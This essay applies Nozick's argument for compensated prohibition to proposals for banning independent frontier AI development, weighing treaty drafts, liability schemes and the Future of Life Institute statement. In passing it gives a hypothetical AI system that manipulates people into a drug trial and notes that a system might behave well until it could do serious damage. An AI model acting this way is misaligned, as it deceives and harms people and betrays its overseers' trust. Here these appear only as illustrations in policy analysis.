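# Forbidding Risky Independent AI Development in Exchange for Compensation: Nozick's Principle Applied

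## The case for trading independent AI development for access

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a territory without a state, where most people have joined one protection firm, the dominant protective agency. A few independents stay outside and punish wrongdoers by their own methods, some of which might hurt the innocent. Nozick argued that the agency may ban these risky methods if it compensates the independents for the resulting disadvantage. In the AI version, a state, coalition or company takes the agency's place, outside developers of advanced AI take the independents' place, and the compensation is model access, meaning permission to use a model that someone else controls. Writers on AI policy have been working out a similar arrangement since 2023. They argue from security and economics, and the comparison with Nozick is added here.

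### Why proponents want to pay

The case begins with harm that spreads beyond whoever causes it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. It compares this with the far smaller risks that governments already spend heavily to reduce, such as those in the nuclear industry. These percentages are opinions about an unprecedented event, with no record to check them against. But the argument for a ban that reaches abroad requires only that an accident in one laboratory would endanger people elsewhere, and that those who are careful could not remove the danger by stopping on their own. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States alone paused, the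 nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If both countries paused, with no enforcement against anyone else, the delay might be perhaps a couple of years.

A ban without compensation conflicts with the interests of those it binds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a voluntary halt would hold even among great powers, since armed forces want the capabilities it would rule out and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Smaller states also have reasons to stay out. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, point out that a country may avoid or evade a safety agreement that it expects to stunt its domestic AI industry, even if countries would collectively gain from it.

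Here the payment comes in. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a state which is behind may do better by cutting its own AI investment and taking a share of the leaders' benefits than by entering a risky race that it will probably lose. A simple inequality captures the reasoning. The state will stop if

s > pV − c − d,

where s is the value of what it gets for stopping, p its chance of winning, V how much better winning is than losing, c the money it saves by staying out, and d the harm it expects its own racing to bring on itself. Suppose V is 100, c is 3 and d is 1. A state with a 5% chance of winning will stop for anything worth more than 1. A state with a 40% chance will want more than 36. So the many countries far from the frontier should be cheap to bring in and the leading rival expensive, which is roughly what the proponents expect. The inequality also explains why some of them want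 to offer reassurance along with goods. Dennis and colleagues mention that a dominant United States might share benefits with competitors to show that their basic economic and security interests will survive. If losing the race looks less like ruin, V falls, and so does the price.

The same reasoning limits what the leaders can safely hand over. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, which tempts the follower into a race it would otherwise have skipped. Sharing therefore raises p in the inequality. O'Keefe (2024) also worries, in *Chips for Peace*, that a recipient might take computing hardware or model weights (the trained parameters of a model), then leave the agreement and keep them. Both considerations favour giving recipients access that the provider can meter and withdraw, rather than assets they can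 keep, but such access leaves recipients dependent on the provider's good faith.

O'Keefe adds a moral argument to the strategic one. He expects AI to favour the countries that develop it first and make it harder for the rest to catch up, and he regards using its gains to lift the whole world economy as a moral imperative. He thinks sharing those gains would also help make the restrictions legitimate as well as popular. He further argues that because China already offers technology to poorer countries on easier terms, an American package that imposes duties must also include benefits worth having.

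Milder forms of the idea have spread through the policy literature. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could give states legitimate access to powerful AI and so, more speculatively, reduce competition among them. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that American offers of money or monitored model access could secure international agreements that would otherwise fail. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States support access to AI applications abroad "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning computing power that other countries could use to train leading models themselves. This requires no ban, since a country that can rent what it wants may never bother to build its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends using chip exports as leverage for deals with countries that lean towards neither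 Washington nor Beijing.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a case in which countries gave up independent development in return for access. In 1964 the United States, a group of European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own and run a global communications satellite system. Members put in capital and paid for their use of the system. In return they received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the inventions and technical data. The founding agreements also ruled out separate regional systems. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival, but they realized their technology was not good enough and bargained for the best deal they could get. The deal gave them some say in important decisions, because the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and needed a further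 12.5%, which it could get only with some European support. When the members renegotiated, they capped the American share at 40% and created a procedure for separate systems.

Intelsat's rules bound only its members. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 launched its own system, Intersputnik, which remained small. Members of an AI agreement motivated by fear of catastrophe could not tolerate an outsider's rival project as easily as Intelsat's members did.

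### What each proposal forbids and offers

Most of the proposals therefore combine an offer to those who join with some means of stopping those who do not, but they differ a great deal in how much they rely on each.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes concentrating development the most. One secure institution would research artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The signatory states would outlaw training runs everywhere else above a set limit in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The paper sets political feasibility aside and gives no voting rule.

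Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes with a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Its author calls the document a work in progress, thinks its specifics are probably wrong, and does not currently plan to continue this line of research. Of these proposals, it is the most specific about what outsiders would receive.

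| Proposal | The ban, and whom it binds | Enforcement | Offer in return | Who can change the rules | Kind of offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, for everyone outside the consortium | Signatories, through cloud providers and export controls | Scientific results first, economic gains later, for signatories | No rule given | Incentive |
| O'Keefe | Frontier AI below common safety standards, for members; high-risk AI, for non-members | Members' own laws, inspections, export controls, expulsion | Subsidised model access, computing capacity, training, cash, for members | Members negotiate the standards | Compensation, for members only |
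| Hendrycks and colleagues | Bids for a monopoly on power, for all great powers; dangerous chips and models, for "rogue actors" | Sabotage by rival states; export controls | Nothing to those stopped; "negotiated benefit-sharing" in a later, calmer period | Each state judges for itself | Neither |
| Dennis and colleagues | No ban of their own; benefits may depend on keeping safety rules | The states that share | Development resources, model access or money | Left to international talks that include poorer countries | Incentive |
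| Forethought, on Intelsat | Separate regional satellite systems, for members, until 1973 | The founding agreements; for AGI, left to future work | Service, returns on capital, technical data | Weighted votes, with the United States needing some allied support | Incentive |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence, for every state | A coalition led by the United States and China: inspection, sanctions, disruption | Possibly security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses | A US–China executive council, open to enlargement | Incentive, in passing |
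| Forethought, draft treaty | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval, for members and for outsiders who want its benefits | Exclusion from AI-related trade | A share of profits, model access, trade and pledges on sovereignty, for outsiders who comply | Votes by equity, 52% American; two thirds for major decisions | Closest to compensation |

The difference in training limits alone changes how much a country would give up. Forethought's limit is a thousand times higher than the one that Hausenloy and colleagues share with Scher and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public parameters, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to the figures that Scher and colleagues use. A country could no longer train such a model under the lower limit, but under Forethought's it could do so freely and would give up only runs hundreds of times larger. Any compensation the leaders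 owe for a ban would therefore be much larger under the lower limit.

Unlike the others, the main scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues has no dominant power. They expect that if any state bids for superintelligence, a rival will disable its project through espionage, covert tampering, cyberattack or, in the last resort, a strike on the data centre, and they note that a single rival who finds the risk unacceptable is enough. In Nozick's terms, this is the state of nature before a dominant protective agency emerges, with every independent enforcing its own judgement against the rest. Nobody has assumed the authority to forbid, so nobody owes the compensation that comes with it. The great powers would, though, jointly restrict some weaker parties, keeping AI chips and dangerous models from rogue actors, which include terrorist groups and "small pariah states". Few people would compensate a terrorist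 group for lost chips, but the people of a pariah state would lose the chips' peaceful uses, such as those in hospitals and schools, along with the dangerous ones.

### Who gets paid

O'Keefe is the proponent who speaks most directly of compensation. He says that sharing the benefits compensates states for what they give up through safety regulation and non-proliferation. But he means member states, which have agreed to regulate their own industries and for which the sharing makes that agreement worthwhile. Non-members get nothing, even though the coalition would try to keep them from developing or even possessing high-risk systems. In Nozick's account, by contrast, the agency owes its clients no compensation for rules they accepted, but does owe it to the independents it stops without their consent.

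O'Keefe answers that membership would be open to most states willing to accept the package, so a state that goes without the benefits has chosen to. This works only if membership really is open, and he leaves undecided whether it should be limited to democracies. If it were, an autocracy could accept every safety rule, be refused membership and still come under the ban, with no compensation and no way to earn it. Even with open membership, a state would have to accept the whole package, including inspections by an international body or by fellow members, to receive what Nozick would have given it for the ban alone.

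The consortium works the same way. Hausenloy and colleagues propose sharing benefits among signatories and imposing export controls on states that do not sign. *Taking control* (2023) presents the same institution but has it ensure that the benefits of safe AI are "globally distributed", which, taken literally, would include non-signatories. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes benefit sharing as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. It also describes a certification scheme in which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Here too, a state that stays outside would face restrictions and receive no share of the benefits.

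Unlike the other proposals, Forethought's draft treaty gives countries that don't join something in return for staying out of frontier training. They could collect a fraction of the profits, buy access to models that the project has opened, trade in products made with AI, and receive a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Of these proposals, it comes closest to Nozick's principle, but it still falls short in several ways.

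Forethought wants outsiders to benefit so that they have less reason to steal model weights, spy, race or take reckless gambles. It calls this arrangement an enforcement mechanism and mentions only in a parenthesis that it is also fairer. But if the only reason to pay a country is that it might otherwise cause trouble, that reason disappears once the country no longer can.

The payment formula also departs from Nozick's principle, under which compensation would depend on what each country lost. The draft reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half divided by population. A country that abandons an advanced AI programme therefore receives the same as a country with the same population that never had one.

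The draft treats whether a country is in good standing as a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them, for a total of 67%, just over two thirds. Acting together, the founders could strip any other country of its benefits without any other votes, and the draft lists influence over decisions among the privileges of members. Good standing also requires that a country has made no cyberattack or other aggressive move against a member, so a country could lose the payment over a dispute unrelated to training AI while the ban stayed in place. Forethought calls the founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give anyone but a single nation a say.

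The draft by Scher and colleagues raises a different difficulty, because the United States and China would bind themselves too. Nozick's agency keeps using its own procedures while it forbids those of others, and his lower standard of compensation covers the disadvantage a ban causes someone relative to everyone else's normal situation. If no one may train large models, outsiders are no worse placed than the powers that wrote the rule, at least for future models. But the agreement would preserve the use of current AI, so the leaders would enter the freeze with better systems than anyone else and keep them for what Scher and colleagues say could be decades. Outsiders could complain of that lasting disadvantage, and access to existing models would be the natural remedy. Scher and colleagues do mention access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but as something that might encourage states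 to join, alongside economic sanctions for cases that need a stronger incentive.

### A bargain and a compensated ban

Except for Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose pure deterrence, the proponents mostly describe a bargain in which one side offers access and the other offers to stop. If the second side refuses, both remain where they were. Nozick instead defended an arrangement in which the agency stops the independent whether or not he agrees, and owes him compensation for doing so. Lawyers make the same distinction between a property rule, under which no one may take what is yours without your consent, and a liability rule, under which others may take it if they compensate you.

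Offering a state access in return for giving up its AI programme needs a different justification from forbidding the programme and compensating the state. Consent justifies the trade. A state that freely accepts has no grounds for complaint, even if its programme was perfectly safe and the dominant power's fears were foolish, because states may sell what they like. Without consent, the dominant power must show that the programme was dangerous enough to forbid. Compensation can't replace that proof, because the dominant power has no right to shut down a harmless laboratory, however much it pays.

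Non-payment also has different consequences under a bargain and a compensated ban. If the dominant power breaks a bargain, the other side may go back to building. If it fails to pay under a compensated ban, then on Nozick's view the ban itself becomes a wrong, because his agency has the right to forbid only if it compensates. A government could reasonably prefer to call the payment an incentive, since it could then cut the payment when its budget shrinks.

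The two arrangements also favor different countries. A bargain gives the most to whoever can do the most damage by refusing. Under the inequality above, the state with a 40% chance of winning can demand thirty-six times as much as the state with a 5% chance. Forethought's draft likewise includes the chip-supplying countries as founders because they have hard power over AI development. A country with no chips, no laboratories and no plausible threat has little to bargain with. It may still lose a good deal from a permanent ban, such as the chance to build an AI industry thirty years from now, and under Nozick's principle it would have a claim to compensation for that loss.

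Nozick's own reasons for not leaving the matter to bargaining favour the party at risk. If someone pays you to refrain from endangering him, he ends up no better off than if you had never existed. Nozick called such an exchange unproductive and thought that the seller could charge for what he gives up by abstaining, but not for the buyer's relief. By the same principle, a state that shuts down a dangerous AI programme could ask for the medicines, revenue and knowledge the programme would have brought it, but not for a premium based on the fear it had caused. A pure bargain allows that premium, which gives every state a motive to appear as dangerous as possible before negotiations start.

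Still, a real bargain has a strong claim to be more legitimate than a prohibition with compensation, because the party that gives something up also decides what it gets in return. O'Keefe wants the states likely to receive benefits to be "in the driver's seat" in saying what would attract them. A government that has named its own terms is in a much better position than one whose compensation is set by the people who shut its laboratories. If every state that matters would agree to such terms, Nozick's principle would not be needed.

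### When the other side refuses

The proponents cannot accept a refusal, because they argue that a single dangerous project could harm everyone. They therefore have to plan for a state that turns the offer down. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, that state would face export controls, then sanctions, then whatever other means members have to disrupt its work. O'Keefe's coalition would keep it from getting the chips. Under Forethought's treaty, it would lose all trade related to AI. These consequences make the offer hard to classify.

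Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) distinguishes threats from offers by asking how the recipient would fare in the normal and morally expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave him worse off than that, even if accepting it would bring benefits. Sabotage counts as a threat by this test, because a state can normally expect others not to destroy its data centres. Export controls are harder to classify. Their defenders can argue that no country has a right to another country's chips and that declining to sell harms no one. But the firms that make the chips may be glad to sell, and their governments forbid it. O'Keefe also estimates that the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so an agreement among them to withhold chips restricts a buyer more than one seller's refusal would.

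Forethought's draft offers outside countries a commitment not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, but only if they comply. Most governments would say they were already entitled to that. Promising to leave a country alone if it does as it is told gives it nothing it didn't already have, so the promise can't count towards its compensation.

European governments also negotiated over Intelsat from a weak position, because they had found that they could not build a rival system. On Forethought's account, that weakness came from the state of their own technology. If a country gives up on frontier AI because a coalition has cut off its chips, the coalition has caused the country's weakness, so the country's agreement is much poorer evidence of fair terms than the Europeans' was.

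So the true counterpart of Nozick's independent is the state that refuses the deal and is then stopped from developing AI, and on his principle it has a claim to compensation. None of these proposals would compensate it, and even Forethought's covers only countries that agree to stop. Proponents have a good reason to exclude holdouts. If holdouts received the same as signatories, signing would bring no advantage, and more states would hold out. A hostile government could also turn the tools it received against those who supplied them.

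Nozick's principle doesn't require equal treatment, though. A coalition could guarantee every country it stops, willing or not, a minimum that covers the disadvantage, and offer more to those that sign, verify and help with enforcement. The minimum need not include anything dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues expect their consortium's first products to be scientific breakthroughs, perhaps new medical treatments, and would reserve them for signatories. But the consortium could share these with another country at little or no extra cost. A coalition that gave them to the countries it had forbidden to build would have a better claim to be following Nozick, and could still bargain with model access, profits and votes.

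## The case for forbidding dangerous development without payment

Many people would refuse even this minimum, because they think a developer who puts other people's lives at risk is owed nothing for being stopped. They can find support in Nozick's book, since he never meant his principle to cover every dangerous act.

Nozick asks whether he must compensate someone he stops, in self-defence, from playing Russian roulette on him. He also asks whether neighbours who forbid a manufacturer to use an efficient but very risky process, harmless if things go well, must compensate him for his losses. "Surely not," Nozick answers. But he thinks that people who forbid an epileptic to drive must compensate the epileptic, so he needs a test that distinguishes this case from the other two.

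Nozick first bases compensation on the kind of activity being forbidden. On this view, people owe compensation when they forbid something that almost everyone does, that matters in ordinary life, and that is especially dangerous when this particular person does it. Driving qualifies, while Russian roulette and exotic manufacturing do not. But he saw that the answer depends on how one describes the act. Russian roulette is also a dangerous way of having fun, exotic manufacturing is a dangerous way of earning a living, and nearly everyone has fun and earns a living.

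Nozick therefore shifted the test from the activity to the person. In the final version, a ban requires compensation only if it leaves someone disadvantaged compared with the normal situation, and losing money is not enough. A manufacturer who loses his most profitable process is worse off, but if he has other profitable ones, he can still make a living as others do. If the process were his only possible livelihood, Nozick thinks perhaps he should be compensated.

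### Driver, factory or roulette player

Nozick was writing in 1974, before frontier models existed, so the comparison has to be built from these cases. Russian roulette fits best in terms of risk, because the developer imposes a chance of death on people who never agreed to it. If the 10% chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues report were right, each person would face the same risk as from a gun with one bullet in ten chambers.

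Frontier AI development seems less like Russian roulette when one considers why developers take the risk. Nozick points out that mines and railways may endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of roulette with enough chambers, and that a society might permit them because they are valuable. Frontier AI could bring new medicines and faster economic growth, so at a low enough risk it would be comparable to railways. The comparison with roulette therefore holds only if the danger is large and the victim is unwilling.

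The factory is a closer match for a company. Few firms train frontier models, the work is productive, and a firm that had to stop could build smaller systems or sell applications that run on another developer's models. Its shareholders might lose billions, but they would still have no claim under the final test, because most firms operate without a frontier laboratory.

It is harder to judge whether a ban would disadvantage a country. Almost no country trains frontier models either, so a ban seems to leave most of them no worse off. But every country has to run an economy and defend itself, and if AI becomes the ordinary means of doing so, a country without it will be at a real disadvantage. This argument is more about using AI than building it, so a country that is forbidden to build AI but can buy what it needs has a much weaker complaint than one that can do neither.

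Forbidding development without payment is easiest to defend when those who impose the ban also obey it. If the dominant power keeps building AI, the closest comparison is the epileptic driver. The dominant power is telling an independent developer to stop because that developer is more dangerous than others who do the same thing, which is also why the law takes away the epileptic's licence.

A further reason to hesitate is that a dominant power that never pays compensation could close a laboratory over a trivial risk. Nozick expected the duty to compensate to prevent such foolish bans, because people would be unwilling to pay for a ban that cost those it disadvantaged more than the added security was worth.

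### Cedars and orchards

American constitutional law has sometimes let governments destroy property without compensation to protect other people. The best-known example is *Miller v. Schoene*, a 1928 Supreme Court case. Cedar rust is a fungus that lives alternately on red cedars and apple trees, ruining apple crops without reducing the value of the cedars. Under a Virginia statute, the state entomologist, Schoene, ordered Miller to cut down a large number of ornamental cedars near orchards. Miller could keep the timber, and a lower court allowed him $100 to remove the trees, but he received nothing for the value of the standing trees or the fall in the value of his land.

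The Supreme Court upheld the order. It reasoned that Virginia had to choose between the two kinds of tree, since doing nothing would have sacrificed the orchards, and that it could save the kind its legislature judged more valuable to the public. The Court saw no need to decide whether the cedars were a nuisance in the ordinary legal sense.

Miller bore the loss even though he had done nothing careless or wrong. By analogy, a well-run laboratory could not demand payment merely because it was innocent. But the Court relied on a comparison of public value, and Nozick's theory does not let a government override one person's rights because others would gain more. Cedar owners could also vote for the Virginia legislature, whereas an independent developer abroad has no vote in the country that shuts it down. Finally, Miller lost ornamental trees from land he could go on using, so his position resembles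 that of the manufacturer with other profitable options.

### Making developers pay for harm

One might even argue that a developer who endangers others should pay compensation rather than receive it. Nozick describes three ways a community can treat a risky act: ban it, allow it if the person taking the risk compensates anyone he harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he endangers, whether or not harm follows.

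In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil starts with compensation for actual harm. Under existing negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and courts interpret this narrowly. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Weil would apply strict liability, under which developers would pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, as people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers already do.

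Liability doesn't cover the worst cases. No one can sue over human extinction, or in a country whose courts have stopped working, and a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt with most of the damages unpaid. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil puts the upper end of current insurance policies at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about a thousand deaths. Once damages would exceed its money and insurance, a company has no financial reason to care how much worse an accident might be.

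Weil would make companies pay for the larger danger after a near miss. He imagines an AI system that cannot honestly recruit enough patients for a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company would pay compensation for their injuries and punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe it took by using the system. On AXRP, he supposes that this decision had a 0.01% chance of causing a million deaths and a 0.0001% chance, or one in a million, of causing human extinction. At $10 million a life, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion and the second $80 billion. Courts would spread these sums over the cases that victims can bring, and would charge the most where preventing the failure would also have reduced the larger risk.

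The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed something similar, with a fixed formula based on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. AXRP's guest finds that formula arbitrary, though he concedes that the quantities in his own formula will be hard to estimate. He also argues against simply taxing large models, since one model can be much more dangerous than another of the same size. His objection applies equally to the training limits in the treaty proposals, which would stop both careful and careless developers.

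The scheme depends on near misses being common. According to Weil, a thousand near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe would let punitive damages cover harms up to a thousand times the insurable maximum, while ten would cover harms only up to ten times the maximum. If the maximum is $10 billion and each life is valued at $10 million, a thousand near misses would cover a million deaths. Covering human extinction would take eight million near misses. An AI system that behaved well until it could do serious damage might cause no near misses before then.

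Liability is also weakest against some of the developers a dominant power would most want to stop. Governments generally have immunity from such suits and respond less to financial losses than companies do. A foreign company may have few assets that a court can seize. Some specialists therefore give liability a smaller role. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) responds to three of them, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

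Part of Weil's plan could work like a ban, though he isn't arguing for one and thinks a worldwide ban would be extremely difficult to enforce. Regulators would estimate the worst harm a model might do and require insurance to match. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil, describes requirements that would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer who couldn't find an insurer couldn't deploy the model and wouldn't be compensated. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also suggests sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, so that money wouldn't go to the people put at risk.

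### Paying people before the catastrophe

A proposal called "apocalypse insurance" would have developers pay everyone they endanger. The idea is based on ordinary insurance. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing damage ten times greater than they could afford. If they pool their money, they can easily cover the one accident they should expect. Under the proposal, it is a kind of theft to take the same chance without insurance, because the person keeps the profits if it goes well and leaves the victims with the loss if it doesn't.

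Insurance against human extinction would cost almost nothing, because no one would be left to make a claim. The developer must therefore pay each person directly, in advance, for permission to put them at risk. Nozick noted that people in danger could benefit while alive by selling the right to any payment due on their death to a company that buys many such claims. No company would buy such a claim for extinction, because no one would survive to pay it.

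Compensating everyone for the risk would be expensive. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one in a million chance of death costs $10 per person, or $80 billion for eight billion people. AXRP's guest describes a company that has the same small chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. Its expected gain is $50 billion, so the gamble is attractive only if the company doesn't have to pay for the risk. At a one in a thousand chance, compensation would be $80 trillion. These estimates are crude because they apply an American figure to the whole world and ignore later generations. At higher odds, many people would refuse any amount, and a scheme that set a price without their consent would protect their lives only by a liability rule.

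This argument would also apply to a dominant power that used it. If the power forbids an independent developer to build AI but keeps building its own, it still endangers the people of the developer's country and owes them compensation for that danger. Free access to its models might be only enough to compensate them for the danger, and not for the ban as well.

Access raises another difficulty because much of its value lies in the future. The proposal would let developers offer a share of gains they haven't yet made. A company that had meant to keep 10% of an AI-built future could offer to keep 9% instead. This offer might nominally be worth more than any insurance premium, but it wouldn't reduce the danger. The proposal's supporters don't expect anyone to set up such a scheme soon, and for now they favour a worldwide shutdown enforced by governments.

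A developer's inability to pay for the harm he might cause also doesn't settle what others owe him. Nozick developed his principle by considering people who take risks without the money or insurance to cover them. Forbidding all such acts would leave little freedom and stop many people who would never have hurt anyone, while permitting them all would leave others to bear the harm. His principle was meant to avoid both results. A laboratory that could never pay for a catastrophe might therefore still have a claim to compensation, if stopping left it without the ordinary opportunities that others have.

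### A ban on everyone

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates, and the institute's site has since shown 71,390. The commentator Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that in the organisers' polling 64% of people agreed and 5% supported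 the status quo.

The statement announced in the Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, offers no payment, but it also exempts no country or company, so nobody would have to stop while a rival carried on. The press release also stresses what AI tools could do for human flourishing. Developers would still have profitable work, as would the manufacturer who has to give up one process.

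The two conditions for lifting the ban have different justifications, however. Self-defence can support requiring scientific consensus on safety, because that condition concerns the danger to others. Public buy-in might be missing even after everyone agreed that a system was safe, because people disliked it or feared for their jobs. A developer stopped for that reason would no longer resemble the roulette player. The statement also doesn't specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met. If some authority cleared one developer and kept the rest waiting, the rest would be in the driver's position again.

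### Harm that depends on a later decision

The man with the revolver is dangerous because of what he is doing now. Much of the danger from AI depends on what someone might choose to do later, and Nozick doubts that this kind of danger justifies forbidding an act.

Nozick begins with war. On the usual view, a country may strike first if its neighbour is about to attack, or has announced that it will attack once it is ready, but not merely because the neighbour is growing stronger and might attack some day. The country may not strike an arming neighbour even if there is a 5% chance of an eventual attack. Yet it may act if the neighbour is about to switch on a device that has a 5% chance of conquering the country and will otherwise do nothing, because the device can do this without any further choice by the neighbour. Nozick suggests that others may not forbid an act that is harmless without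 a further wrongful decision, unless the act is a planned step towards that wrong.

A model that might cause a catastrophe by itself resembles the device. Nozick asks whether the push towards harm is already beyond the agent's control, and once the model is running it may be beyond the developer's, even if the model has yet to "decide" anything. Others could then forbid him to run it. They could also forbid the training if the model might do harm while still in the laboratory, or if he had already committed himself to releasing it. If only release is dangerous and he has not decided on it, the principle protects the training.

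It also seems to protect a developer whose model other people might misuse. Nozick's example is someone who publishes the plans of bank alarm systems, which hurt nobody unless a thief decides to use them. The developer of an open-weight model, which anybody can download and alter, would have the same protection if the model had honest uses.

This is hard to accept when the misuse could kill millions. One person's future choice is uncertain, but if a million strangers can download a model that would let any of them start an epidemic, somebody will almost certainly try, and the victims face much the same risk as they would from the device. Nozick considers the objection that those who wait may be too weak to resist by the time the wrong occurs. He replies that it is "not absurd" to make them wait, and leaves the theory behind his distinction for another occasion. That reply may be good enough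 for rival protection agencies, which can usually still defend themselves after a first attack, but it is a poor answer to the threat of an epidemic.

The principle is more convincing when applied to rivalry between states. A government that builds AI for its own defence, with no plan to attack anyone, is arming itself. On Nozick's view, its neighbours may not stop it merely because it might later misuse its strength. A dominant power that wants to forbid the programme has to show that the technology is dangerous in itself or that the government is already planning an attack.

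Even when people may restrain someone for what he might do, Nozick requires them to compensate him. He discusses curfews, gun control and the detention of people who have committed no crime but seem likely to. He doesn't object to such measures for acting before any harm occurs, since every legal system does this when it forbids private justice. But he would condemn any scheme without adequate compensation. He imagines detaining people in a guarded area with resort hotels, pleasant enough that some people would try to get in.

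The roulette player gets no compensation because stopping him leaves him free to live an almost entirely normal life, whereas confining him for years because he might play would take most of that life away. A ban on AI development can fall anywhere between these two cases. If it covers only the largest training runs, a country keeps nearly everything that other countries have. But a dominant power might also cut off advanced chips and restrict research to enforce the ban. Hospitals and universities that never meant to train a frontier model would then lose equipment they needed, and on Nozick's account they could have a claim to compensation even if the developer had none.

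## The case against letting a dominant power forbid its rivals

Anyone who defends a ban on AI development, compensated or not, assumes that a dominant power may sometimes stop others from building what it fears. Anarchists reject that assumption, and Nozick wrote *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* partly to answer them. The philosopher Eric Mack recounts in an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary that a long conversation with the economist Murray Rothbard in the late 1960s led Nozick to ask whether even a minimal state could exist without violating rights. Rothbard thought it could not, because a state has to stop others from selling protection, and they do no wrong by selling it.

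Nozick replied that a dominant agency could become a minimal state, one that only protects people's rights, by forbidding the independents' risky methods and compensating them. Some critics argue only that the agency never becomes a legitimate state. A dominant power could accept this and still close a dangerous laboratory, because it would be claiming a right to protect its people, not to govern. Other critics deny that anyone may forbid an act merely because it is risky, or that compensation makes any difference. If they are right, the case for a compensated ban fails too.

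### Whether the agency becomes a state

The philosopher John Sanders, in *The Free Market Model Versus Government*, judges Nozick by his own definition, which says that a state must announce that it will punish everyone it finds using force without its permission. But Nozick's agency has only the rights that its clients have handed over. It can't interfere in a quarrel between two independents or stop an independent from punishing one of its clients by a method it knows to be reliable. It therefore can't make the announcement that a state must make without threatening to violate rights.

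The agency also doesn't protect everyone in its territory, which people usually expect a state to do. It owes protection only to its clients and to the independents whose methods it has forbidden, and it owes those independents protection only in disputes with its clients. Nozick's best reply is that real states also let people settle some disputes privately. He loosened his definition of a state and sometimes wrote of a "statelike entity" instead.

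Sanders reaches this result even after granting the principle of compensation, so his main objection does not undermine the ban. It does suggest that a dominant power acting for its own people could not forbid an AI system that endangered only the people of the country that built it, unless they asked for help. But proponents of a ban fear accidents that would spread across borders.

Rothbard also argues that every state whose origins are known began in violence and conquest, and that free competition need not produce a dominant agency. For centuries, several kinds of court competed for merchants' business at the fairs of Champagne, and none displaced the others. This weakens Nozick's account of how states could arise, but the right to defend oneself doesn't depend on how one became strong, so a government with a shameful past may still stop someone from releasing a plague.

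Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, goes furthest in criticizing Nozick's argument, which he divides into three stages. People form protection agencies, one agency or alliance becomes dominant, and it then forbids outsiders from risky enforcement and compensates them. Warren thinks all three stages fail if Nozick has to show that events would have gone this way. If Nozick has to show only that they could have, Warren accepts the first two stages but still rejects the third.

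The compensated ban is that third stage, so Warren's verdict on AI rests on his objections to forbidding risk in exchange for compensation, which he largely shares with the older critics.

### Risk without aggression

Rothbard's central objection, in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State* (Mises Daily), is that people may use force only against someone who is committing an overt act of aggression, not against someone who is doing something risky. Once fear of what others might do can justify coercion, he sees no limit short of a totalitarian state. By that reasoning, he argues, the state could lock up all the teenagers in a group with a high crime rate if it compensated them with good food and playgrounds. It could also bring back Prohibition, because drinkers cause more crime and more road accidents, and compensate them with free grape juice.

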